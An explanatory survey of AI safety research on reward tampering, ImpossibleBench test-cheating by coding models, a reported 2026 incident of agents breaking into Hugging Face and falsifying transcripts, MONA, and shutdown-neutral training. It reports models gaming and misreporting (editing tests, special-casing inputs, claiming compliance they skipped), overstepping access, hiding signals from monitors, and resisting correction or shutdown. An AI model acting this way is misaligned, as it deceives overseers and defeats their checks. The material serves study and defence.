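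*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that defining utility over states does not guarantee that an agent will avoid self-delusion, because some such utilities directly favour it. The camera is part of the world, so a utility over the world's true state can assign high value to states in which the camera shows red. The paper also describes a less direct route, in which an agent that learns from evidence which utility it should maximise shifts that evidence towards a utility that is easier to satisfy. For example, a robot that learns its task from the designer's comments might gain by prompting comments that suggest an easy task.

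### Changing the rule or changing its input

A robot can fake the readings that go into its reward, and it might also rewrite the program that turns them into reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) describe the first as tampering with the reward function's input and the second as tampering with the reward function itself. They analyse when each is an instrumental goal for a reinforcement-learning agent, and describe design principles that remove the incentive. Each kind of tampering needs its own principles, which can be combined to prevent both.

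The lamp example shows why one remedy isn't enough. Suppose the red button works 80% of the time and otherwise turns the lamp green. The robot has ten steps, and the original rule gives a reward of 1 for each red step. Fitting the filter and rewriting the rule each take one step, during which the lamp stays dark. Once rewritten, the rule gives a reward of 10 per step whatever happens. The table gives the expected value of three plans under four objectives.

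| What the robot maximises | Press red ten times | Fit the filter, then press red | Rewrite the rule, then press red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay under the rule in force, judged by the camera | 8 | 9 | 90 |
| Pay under the rule in force, judged by the lamp | 8 | 7.2 | 90 |
| Pay under the original rule, judged by the camera | 8 | 9 | 7.2 |
| Pay under the original rule, judged by the lamp | 8 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

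Judging by the lamp removes the reason to fit the filter, and judging by the original rule removes the reason to rewrite that rule. Only the last objective makes honest work the best of the three plans. It assumes that the robot can estimate the lamp's colour correctly, a problem that Hibbard's proposal leaves unsolved.

In a related result, Hibbard proves that an agent able to modify itself won't change its own utility function if it discounts the future at a constant rate, its environment can't read or alter its program, and it changes itself only for a strict gain. The agent judges the consequences of every change by its current utility function, and a future self with a different goal would usually do worse by that standard.

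Removing the incentive to tamper in this way may strengthen the incentive to resist correction. Suppose the designer realises that the lamp should have been green and plans to correct the rule after the first step. By the original rule, a robot that allows the correction loses up to 7.2 expected red steps. It therefore has reason to prevent the correction, much as Omohundro predicted when he listed protecting goals among the basic drives.

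### Coding models and impossible tests

These results describe optimal agents. Coding models provide evidence about trained agents, because developers usually judge their work by a record of whether the code passes a set of tests. Wang and colleagues put rewriting tests in the same category as reward tampering and exploiting logs, since in each case the model acts on what people use to check it.

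Zhong and colleagues built *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often models pass tests by violating the written task. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to repair real software, and 103 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and changed the tests to contradict the task descriptions. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different answers for the same input. A model that does what the task describes must fail, so the pass rate measures how often models cheat.

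The models could read and edit the tests, but the main instructions told them not to change the tests and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off repair tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, though only 2.9% of the one-off programming problems. On the conflicting repair tasks, OpenAI's o3 passed 49% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

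The methods resemble both kinds of tampering. Some models edited the tests, which changes the scoring rule. Others left the tests unchanged and wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the expected answer. GPT-5 once created a value that counted as equal to any piece of text, so two contradictory tests both passed. On the conflicting repair tasks, editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods.

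This affects which defences work. Making the tests read-only, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, stops a model from rewriting the rule but not from writing code for one particular test. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

Calling every pass a cheat is debatable under the loosest prompt, which told models to follow the description *and* pass all the tests. A model that passed was obeying one of two incompatible requests. But when Zhong and colleagues dropped the request to pass the tests, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on over 85% of the conflicting programming problems. The strictest prompt cut this rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

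Models cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easier, which suggests that cheating isn't only a last resort for models that can't do the work. More capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, so cheating doesn't have to increase with capability.

No model received a reward during these tests, so the results concern habits or goals the models already had and don't show how the models acquired them. An earlier experiment, described by Zhong and colleagues, comes closer to showing this. Carson Denison and others (2024) trained language models in simple environments with scoring that was easy to exploit. The models went on to exploit more complex environments, and sometimes altered their own reward function and training code.

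A model's measured ability can depend heavily on whether the evaluator trusts the record. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, METR's 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when it counted attempts with apparent cheating as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and the comparison doesn't isolate a cause of the cheating.

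### Agents that tried to work out their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 700 agents took part. The agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

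Many of the agents had tasks that, by mistake, were impossible to complete in the required way. They had already found other ways to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also read a transcript of their actions and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They spent days trying to get past this check. METR's understanding is that OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting their answers.

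The imagined check is an objective over action-observation histories, because it gives two correct answers different scores depending on how the agent reached them. That should make it harder to satisfy by cheating. But the score depends on a log of the agent's actions, so the agent has reason to control the log too. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its data expressed clear interest in altering their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries, though the falsifications METR found were all small trials.

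The agents' motives are harder to establish. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined in anyway. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) made a similar claim about earlier models, whose written reasoning indicated that they knew users wouldn't want them to cheat. Misunderstanding the task is therefore a poor explanation for these cases.

A simple desire for a high score doesn't explain all of the agents' behaviour either. Some agents in the July test ran experiments to gather information for the others, even though these experiments could easily have made them fail their own tasks. An agent that maximised only its own score would have had little reason to do this. METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help other agents, and one researcher noted that they had sometimes been trained to collaborate, which could explain it. METR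 didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training. It also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and warns that they made errors and may have described the behaviour too charitably.

*ImpossibleBench* includes a small test of whether models value passing for its own sake. In one variation, Zhong and colleagues let a model end its task by reporting that the task needed a person's attention. On the conflicting repair tasks, this option lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. A model determined to pass would have no reason to use the option. GPT-5 and o3 may have usually cheated because they had no other obvious way to finish, or they may have treated the report as another way to succeed. Performance on the original tasks fell only slightly, so a designer can offer the option without knowing which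 explanation is right.

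## Judging outcomes and judging actions

The agents that attacked Hugging Face believed that even a correct answer would fail if they had reached it improperly. Many proxies, however, score only the result. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes regardless of which actions produced them, and deontological if it scores the actions directly. They argue that almost any fixed consequentialist proxy leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough.

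In their model, an outcome can be a whole observation history. "Exactly one red step" is therefore a consequentialist objective for the lamp robot, even though it depends on the entire run. A reward for pressing the red button is not consequentialist, because it depends on the action itself. The distinction is less clear when observations reveal actions, such as when a display shows the robot the last button it pressed.

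### Two baselines and a threshold

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The true reward of every outcome lies between −1 and 1. The "contemporary value" is the highest expected true reward of any policy that reflects no information about the environment or about what the designer wants. If an untrained neural network controls a humanoid robot, for example, the robot will probably fall over and stay there, which is useless but harmless.

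The "primordial value" is the best expected true reward that an agent can get if it knows the environment and maximises its objective perfectly, but its objective reflects no information about what the designer wants. Suppose a superintelligent robot's objective is an untrained network that gives arbitrary scores to camera images. The robot would rearrange the world to produce the highest-scoring images, and the result might look nothing like the world people know.

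Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is much higher. They set a safety threshold between the two and call any expected true reward below it catastrophic. In this technical sense, the word covers any result that falls well short of what an incompetent agent would have left in place, and how terrible that would be depends on the case.

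Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as it does today. Suppose the agent's proxy rewards it for fewer outages and for code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent could loosen the safety limits that trigger them, then alter the simulator so the tests still pass. The company could rule out this trick once it had thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many such tricks to list in advance.

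### How much a designer would have to specify

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the true objective that a safe proxy must contain. Let *v* be the safety threshold, and let *q* be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward around it. For each outcome, take the probability that a capable agent could produce it if it tried, averaged over the environments that might turn out to be the real one. The attainability *α* is the highest such probability for any outcome. If the expected true reward is at least *v*, the proxy must contain at least

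(1/*α*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*q*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *q*))]

bits of information about the true objective.

This example shows where the two factors come from. A diner with many allergies sends a friend to buy dinner. There are 1,000 restaurants, no two serve the same dish, and only one, picked at random, will be open. Each dish has a 1% chance of being safe, independently of the others. The diner knows which dishes are safe and writes a note that ranks every dish. The friend buys the highest-ranked dish on the open restaurant's menu.

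A note with no useful information gives a 1% chance of a safe meal. Suppose the diner wants a 50% chance. On a single menu, that improvement takes at least 2.33 bits, the value of the square brackets when *v* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.01. But the diner doesn't know which restaurant will be open, so the note has to cover all 1,000 menus, and information about one menu doesn't help with another. Covering some menus better than others wouldn't shorten the note, because each further improvement on the same menu takes more bits than the last. The note therefore needs at least 2,330 bits.

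Marklund and colleagues prove a simplified case of the theorem in the same way. They sort the outcomes at random into 1/*α* groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer has to fix the proxy before anyone knows which one, so the outcome the proxy ranks highest in each group has to be probably safe.

If attainability is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.29 megabytes, which is less than a typical phone photo. A person's choice between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so a designer who learned the objective from such choices would need at least 2.3 million of them. A large company could probably collect that many. Under the theorem, a proxy with less information than the minimum can't be safe, but one that reaches the minimum may still be unsafe.

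### When the bound is prohibitive

The minimum grows in proportion to 1/*α* but only slowly as *q* shrinks. With a threshold of 0.5, it is:

| Attainability | *q* = 0.01 | *q* = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.29 megabytes | 1.1 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 0.29 gigabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 0.29 terabytes | 1.1 terabytes |

Attainability can be far lower than this when an outcome is a complete observation history. Suppose the agent observes 100 coin tosses that it can't influence and whose results presumably don't matter to the designer. No single history then has an attainability above 1/2¹⁰⁰, and the minimum rises to about 3 × 10³⁰ bits.

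The number is so large because the theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, knowing the reward of one history doesn't help predict the reward of another, even if the two differ only in one coin toss. Real preferences follow patterns, so a short rule can cover many outcomes. For example, a diner who can't eat nuts or shellfish can cover every menu by writing "no nuts, no shellfish".

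Marklund and colleagues estimate informally that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But by their own analysis, the relevant quantity is the information needed to identify *some* safe outcome. If one dish in a million is safe, identifying a safe one takes about 20 bits, however long the recipes are. Safe records could be extremely rare among those a terabyte long, since most are noise, but length alone doesn't show that.

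A second theorem partly relaxes the assumption of independence. It assumes that outcomes fall into known groups, with the same true reward within each group and independent rewards across groups. The formula stays the same, except that *α* is now the probability of reaching the most attainable group. If all histories that differ only in the coin tosses are grouped together, the tosses no longer affect the calculation. In the restaurant example, if all plain rice dishes are equally safe and nine restaurants in ten serve one, the minimum falls from 2,330 bits to 2.6 bits.

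Marklund and colleagues doubt that this would help the coding agent much. Similar outcomes may be attainable in the same circumstances, in which case a group is no easier to reach than one of its members. If instead each outcome has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, a group of ten million almost certainly contains one that the agent can reach, and the minimum falls to about 2.3 bits. The theorems don't show which of these extremes is closer to real software, and Marklund and colleagues leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

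Both theorems also assume that knowing what is attainable gives no hint about what is good. In practice it may give some, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves.

The paper's abstract claims that the results apply to any objective that modern industrial methods produce. The theorems support this only where people's preferences meet these conditions and the agent maximises its proxy perfectly. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that today's AI systems typically stop learning before release and don't explicitly maximise anything afterwards, and they leave open the question of when such systems are safe.

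### Limited optimisation

A proxy with very little information can still be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law". Their limited agent starts by giving equal probability to each of the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true objective. It then multiplies each policy's probability by e^(*λ* × proxy value), where *λ* measures optimisation pressure, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

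Suppose 1,000 policies look equally good in advance. Of these, 900 are ordinary, with a true value of 0.5 and a proxy value of 0. Another 99 are excellent, with a value of 1 on both measures. The last one is a disaster, with a true value of 0 but a proxy value of 2. With no pressure, the expected true value is 0.55. It rises to 0.74 at *λ* = 3, because the agent chooses excellent policies more often. It falls to 0.40 at *λ* = 5 and almost to zero at *λ* = 10, where the agent nearly always chooses the disaster.

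The theorem shows that if there is some chance that the starting policies differ in true value, then for any limit on information, however tight, some proxy within the limit and some positive pressure do better than the contemporary value. Developers apply a similar limit when they keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning. But they can't use the theorem to determine how much pressure is safe for the proxy they actually have. Limiting pressure also gives up some of the value that a more capable agent could provide, as stopping training early does.

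### Rewarding what the agent does

An objective that scores actions is not subject to the information bound. For example, the designer can reward the robot for doing whatever a particular untrained network would do. This requires no information about the true objective, and an optimal robot achieves the contemporary value by falling over. Similarly, unrestricted utilities over action-observation histories create no overall incentive for an agent to stay on, but most of them reward behaviour nobody wants. The hard part is scoring actions so that the agent is useful.

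Imitation is the simplest option. The designer records what people do in various situations and rewards the agent for doing the same. This works only for tasks that people can already do. A consequentialist objective can reward an agent for curing cancer even if the designer doesn't know how. Marklund and colleagues think this is why such objectives hold both the promise and the danger of superintelligence.

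An overseer may be able to recognise a good action that they couldn't have come up with. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for "approval-directed agents", which choose the action their overseer would rate most highly. A related method, process supervision, rewards each step of a solution, such as each line of a mathematical argument, either in addition to the final answer or instead of it.

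Process supervision doesn't remove the incentive to plan for a high score later. If the training method adds up the rewards for all the steps, the best policy takes steps that both look good and lead to high rewards afterwards. The agent can then use an early step to set up a trick that raises its reward at the end.

### Optimising one step at a time

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes later rewards from the calculation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows it. Under MONA, training in a state *s* favours the action *a* with the highest value of

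*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The approval must not depend on what happens after the action.

When a camera judged the lamp, the lamp robot could raise its expected return from 8 to 9 by fitting the red filter first. Under MONA, pressing red at the first step has an expected immediate reward of 0.8, and fitting the filter has none. The robot will therefore fit the filter only if the overseer's approval for doing so is at least 0.8 higher than for pressing red. An overseer who sees no good reason to fit the filter won't give it that much extra approval, even without realising that it would fool the camera.

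Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove a general version of this result. At each step, an ordinary agent can have an incentive to control any later state or reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval.

MONA also makes it safe to reward a step for its future value, which failed badly for the gold-prospecting robot. That robot's learned reward was about 18.6 for digging and 19.8 for collecting gold. An agent that adds up these rewards digs forever, but one that compares only the rewards for the next step collects the gold. Farquhar and colleagues show that if the approval exactly equals the expected future return under an optimal policy, the MONA agent is itself optimal.

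### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, using the same rewards for both.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote the code. Another copy of the model rated the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. The reward for the code depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For one sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The reward included a small penalty for long code, so leaving out the sorting function saved eight characters and gained 0.016. The MONA agent sorted the list. Its measured reward was lower overall, but its code did better on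 a separate set of good tests. (The prompt told both agents to act as bad programmers, because the original model was already too good at these problems to improve much.)

In the second environment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers invented the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

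The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the ordinary agent scored higher. Changing only the nationality on an application made the ordinary agent's decisions much less accurate, but not the MONA agent's. The ordinary agent had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor detected almost nothing, and average penalties were below 0.002 out of a possible 1.

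The experiment shows that a monitor can miss a hidden signal, but it is weak evidence that the monitor causes the hiding. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead. They think the original model was already reluctant to mention nationality.

The third environment was a grid of 16 squares, with a simple agent and no language model. The agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera would then end the episode. By blocking the camera with one box first, it could push both boxes in and collect a reward of 2 instead of 1, minus 0.01 for each step. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step ahead pushed in a single box. Agents that optimised over more steps blocked the camera more often. In a further test, MONA training stopped an agent that had always blocked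 the camera from doing so, which means it can remove the behaviour as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

The approval in this environment came from a policy that already did the task properly, so the result shows what good approval can achieve but provides little evidence about whether a person could provide it. With a lot of noise added to the approval, the agent had to optimise over more steps to do the task reliably, though at some horizons it still performed well without using the trick.

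### What MONA gives up

An agent that maximises total reward will normally collect more of it than one that looks only one step ahead. Forgoing the extra reward is welcome when it comes from a trick, but it can also come from a good plan that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have struggled to learn that move, because no overseer would have approved it.

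MONA can still do more than imitate an expert. If the approval for each action is the return that an expert would expect to get after it, an ideal MONA agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. Even so, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems. They think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking, and that MONA may become necessary when they no longer can.

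MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step. In the programming environment, the agent could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, as some models did in *ImpossibleBench*. A designer can reduce this risk by making each step small enough to judge reliably, but that leaves the agent even less room to plan. Longer tricks also remain possible, since an agent may stumble into one whose steps each look good.

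### Approval is also a proxy

Rewarding an agent for an overseer's approval of its actions, instead of for outcomes, moves the problem of specifying an objective to the overseer. The overseer can misjudge an action, and the agent has an incentive to make its current action look better than it is. Language models that tell people what they want to hear already gain approval this way.

Overseers also judge actions largely by their expected results. Someone who approves of a summary because it will lead to a good loan decision still cares about the decision. Under MONA, the overseer has to predict whether an action will help, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the training process searches for actions that turn out to earn high reward.

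This protection weakens as approval depends more on real outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment by giving each summary to a separate, fixed model and basing approval on that model's decision. The MONA agent then learned to use tone to convey nationality, and the fixed model responded to it. Asking better forecasters can cause the same problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward, and an overseer who relied on their forecast would reward the trick without understanding it.

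The information bound helps explain one advantage of approval. If the friend can phone from the open restaurant, the diner has to choose from only one menu, which takes at least 2.33 bits instead of 2,330. Marklund and colleagues likewise suggest that designers keep updating the objective as the agent works. The advantage is smaller if a company trains a model of its overseers' approval and then stops asking them, because the model, much like the note, has to cover new situations in advance.

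Farquhar and colleagues also mention Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that an agent may learn to pursue longer-term goals even when its training is myopic. MONA removes the reward for planning a trick across several steps, but an agent that already has some goal of its own might still plan one.

### What the agent reports and what it does

An objective meant to score actions may instead score the agent's description of them. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, gives the example of an auditor who tells an AI assistant to open fifty files one at a time. The assistant agrees, then processes them all with a single command. If training rewards only the assistant's text, the assistant gets the same reward whether or not it follows the procedure.

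Shin tested six language models, all from 2025 or earlier, and compared what they wrote with logs of the tools they used. In 60 sessions with the default prompt, no model read the files individually. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to follow the procedure in all ten of its sessions but never did.

However, Shin gives the default prompt as "check these files", which doesn't itself ask for the files to be read one by one. When the prompt explicitly prohibited reading them in batches, compliance varied enormously:

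| Model | Default prompt | Explicit ban on batches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 93% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |

A single correction also produced compliance in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it under the default prompt. Much of the main result may therefore have come from an unclear request. The results for GPT-4o and Llama are harder to explain that way.

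Models recorded reasons for their decisions in 97% of sessions but masked personal data before analysing it in only 4%. Shin argues that this is because training rewards text without observing behaviour, so it rewards the first habit and not the second. That is plausible, but none of the main experiments varies the training reward, so they can't distinguish this explanation from others, such as how familiar each procedure is.

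The paper's first theorem is also weaker than the paper's claim that the gap is "structurally inevitable". If the reward depends only on text, a policy that follows the procedure and one that doesn't can earn the same reward. The reward then gives the agent no reason either to follow the procedure or to skip it. A preference for shortcuts has to come from something else, such as a penalty for each extra step.

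By the second theorem, nobody can recover from the text alone what the text doesn't reflect. How much a real text reflects is an empirical question. Nine people who saw only the text, judging by majority vote, correctly identified none of 15 compliant sessions. Random guesses among the three possible answers would get about five right, so the raters probably lacked information and also leaned towards suspicion. Language models did better in a preliminary test, with average accuracies of 40–53% on the full set of sessions.

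The loan experiment is firmer evidence that rewarding the right appearance can leave the process unchanged, because it compared two training methods under the same monitor. The monitor penalised almost nothing in the ordinary agent's summaries, yet the agent's decisions still depended on nationality. If an agent uses tools, a designer can score the log of its tool calls instead of its own account of what it did. The reward then depends on the procedure, but the agent also has a reason to control the log.

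## Trajectory objectives built to remove an incentive

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that preferences purely about future states conflict with corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people switch it off or change its goals. A corrigible agent doesn't disable its off switch, press it, or talk anyone into pressing it. Byrnes thought an agent could be corrigible if it also had other kinds of preferences, which he called preferences over trajectories. A commenter objected that Turner had found more power-seeking with objectives over trajectories than with objectives over states.

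Turner and Byrnes can both be right. Turner counted all utilities over observation histories, and most of those favour staying on. Byrnes wanted to pick a particular objective, and a designer can pick one from the minority. Byrnes also defined preferences over trajectories more broadly. His definition includes a refusal to turn left at this moment, because it ranks every trajectory with that left turn below all the others. That preference depends on an action, and Turner found no overall pressure to stay on when utilities can depend on actions. Byrnes replaced "preferences over trajectories" with "any other kind of preference" because the original phrase had confused several readers.

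He sketched an agent that wants paperclips but scores each plan on both how well it fits "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". The second criterion covers the whole course of the plan, because if humans only had to end up in control, the agent could disempower them now and restore their control later.

Whether the agent still has reason to disable its off switch depends on how it combines the two scores. Suppose a plan earns one point per paperclip, plus 1,000 points if people remain in control. Disabling the switch is then worthwhile if it yields more than 1,000 extra paperclips. The agent could instead reject every plan that fails the control test, but it would then search for plans that pass, including those that pass only because the test is faulty. One commenter made this objection, and Byrnes agreed that it is an open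 question what the agent should do in strange situations where its concepts break down. He was also not certain that "the humans remain in control" is the right concept.

In 2025, another critic complained that Byrnes still hadn't specified the trade-off. Byrnes accepted that he had no concrete utility function to offer but replied, in line with Shah's argument, that calling an agent a utility maximiser doesn't by itself tell us how it will behave. The critic also took utility to depend on the world's whole trajectory, so the two agreed that an agent can value more than the distant future. The critic's remaining complaint was that most of the work of designing such an agent had not been done.

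### Deference that outcomes can't express

Turner made part of Byrnes's claim precise in *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent* (2021), which argues that some kinds of deference violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if preferences are only over outcomes. In the lamp example, suppose the outcome is the lamp's final colour. The robot can accept the designer's correction, which settles the colour, or block it and choose the colour itself.

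If a robot's utility depends only on the lamp's final colour, it cannot prefer accepting both possible corrections to blocking them. To prefer accepting "make it red" over blocking that correction and making the lamp green, it must value red above green. To prefer accepting "make it green" over blocking that correction and making the lamp red, it must value green above red. A robot that values the colours equally has no reason to block either correction, but it also has no reason to do anything useful.

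The designer can include the request in the outcome and give a utility of 1 when the colour matches it. The robot then has reason to obey either request. But suppose the red button always works and the green one works 80% of the time. If the designer is equally likely to ask for either colour, the robot's expected utility is 0.9. Persuading the designer to ask for red raises it to 1. The outcome "asked for red, got red" is the same whether or not the robot persuaded the designer, so the objective must also depend on how the request came about to remove this incentive.

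| What the designer wants from the robot | What the objective has to cover |
|---|---|
| To end up switched off | The final state |
| To produce the requested colour | The request and the final colour |
| To leave the request alone | How the request came about |

A utility over histories can express all three if the history records enough, but the designer still has to define manipulation.

Off switches raise the same difficulty. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 if nobody presses the switch, 5 if someone presses it and the robot turns off, and 0 if someone presses it and the robot stays on. The robot obeys the switch, but it also has reason to stop people from wanting to press it. Raising the reward for turning off from 5 to 10 removes that reason only while the two rewards are exactly equal. If the robot's work becomes worth 10.1, the robot has reason to prevent a press, and if the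 work becomes worth 9.9, the robot has reason to cause one.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a general theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button itself if it has the opposite preference.

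### No preference about when to stop

Theorems like this one assume that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it can compare any two trajectories. Thornley proposes dropping this assumption and requiring "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST). A trajectory here includes both states and actions, and its length is the time until shutdown.

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
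- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

An agent prefers *X* to *Y* if it always chooses *X* when offered both, and has no preference if it chooses at random. Suppose a lamp robot always chooses five red steps over five green steps, but chooses at random between two red steps and five steps of either colour. No utility function can represent this pattern, because two red steps would need the same utility as both five red steps and five green steps. Turner's counts of utility functions therefore don't cover such an agent.

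A robot that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would not be very reassuring. But outside simple tests, an agent can rarely be certain when people will shut it down. Each shutdown time remains possible whether or not the agent resists, so it is choosing between two lotteries over the same set of trajectory lengths. Thornley argues that in such choices POST leads to a firmer condition, which he calls Neutrality.

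In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to satisfy POST. The paper's revised version tests language models on choices like the following. A model is drafting a mayor's speech that will be scored out of 10. It can leave its shutdown time alone, or spend effort making a late shutdown more likely, which lowers the quality of the speech.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Chance of late shutdown | Score if late | Expected score |
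|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 60% | 4 | 40% | 9 | 6.0 |
| Interfere | 30% | 3 | 70% | 8 | 6.5 |

A model that maximises its expected score interferes. A neutral model compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Leaving things alone is one point better whether shutdown comes early or late, so the neutral model never interferes.

To get from POST to Neutrality, Thornley assumes that an agent won't give up anything to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them. If you don't mind whether you win tea or coffee in a raffle, you won't bribe the organiser to make tea more likely. Likewise, an agent with no preference between early and late shutdown won't give up anything to make late shutdown more likely. Resisting shutdown nearly always takes time or energy that the agent could have used for its task, so a neutral agent almost never resists.

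Neutrality doesn't settle every choice. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or $3 later if it is still running. The first option is better if shutdown comes early, and the second if it comes late. Thornley's extension, Neutrality+, adds up the utilities for the possible shutdown times and ignores their probabilities. If utility is measured on the same scale for both times, the first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits. It can therefore make long-term investments, even though it won't spend resources to prolong its own operation.

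### Training an agent to choose at random

An ordinary reward can't make random choice strictly best, for the same reason that no weighted sum could favour the coin toss between two plants. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues avoid this limit with a reward called DReST, which scores a series of runs. They first tried it on simple agents that collect coins in a gridworld, a small grid of squares.

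The agent repeats the same task many times without remembering its earlier runs. In run *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

*λ*^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here *λ* is a number between 0 and 1, *a* is how many earlier runs had the same length as this one, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. With *λ* = 0.9 and two lengths, the multiplier in the second run is about 1.05 if the agent changes length and 0.95 if it repeats the first run's length. If the agent chooses the same length 32 times, the multiplier in its last run is about 0.2. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability. Longer runs usually offer more coins, and dividing by *m* removes that advantage.

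Cullen and colleagues trained neural-network agents on many gridworlds and tested them on new ones. They measured how randomly the agents chose a length, on a scale where an even split scores 1 and an 80–20 split about 0.72. Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0, while the DReST agents averaged about 0.75 and 0.77 with two learning algorithms. The DReST agents also collected a larger share of the coins available for the length they chose, 74% against 67% and 64% for the agents with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from overfitting to the training grids.

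For the revised version, they trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written choices in which the length of each option was certain. Both models became almost perfectly random about length while still choosing the best option of each length. The more important test used 500 choices of a kind that didn't appear in training, like the one about the speech.

| Model | Average probability of interfering, before and after | Share of choices where interfering was likelier, before and after |
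|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62%, 30% | 59%, 0.6% |
| Llama | 42%, 23% | 53%, 0% |

This supports Thornley's prediction that training on POST also makes an agent more neutral. But a neutral model would have zero probability of interfering. A model that interferes with a probability of 30% at each of ten independent decisions has a 97% chance of interfering at least once. Always taking the likelier answer would nearly eliminate interference in this test. Llama also became reluctant to change its shutdown time even when that improved the score at every possible time, a broader effect than intended. In an earlier experiment, where a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to gain more time, training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

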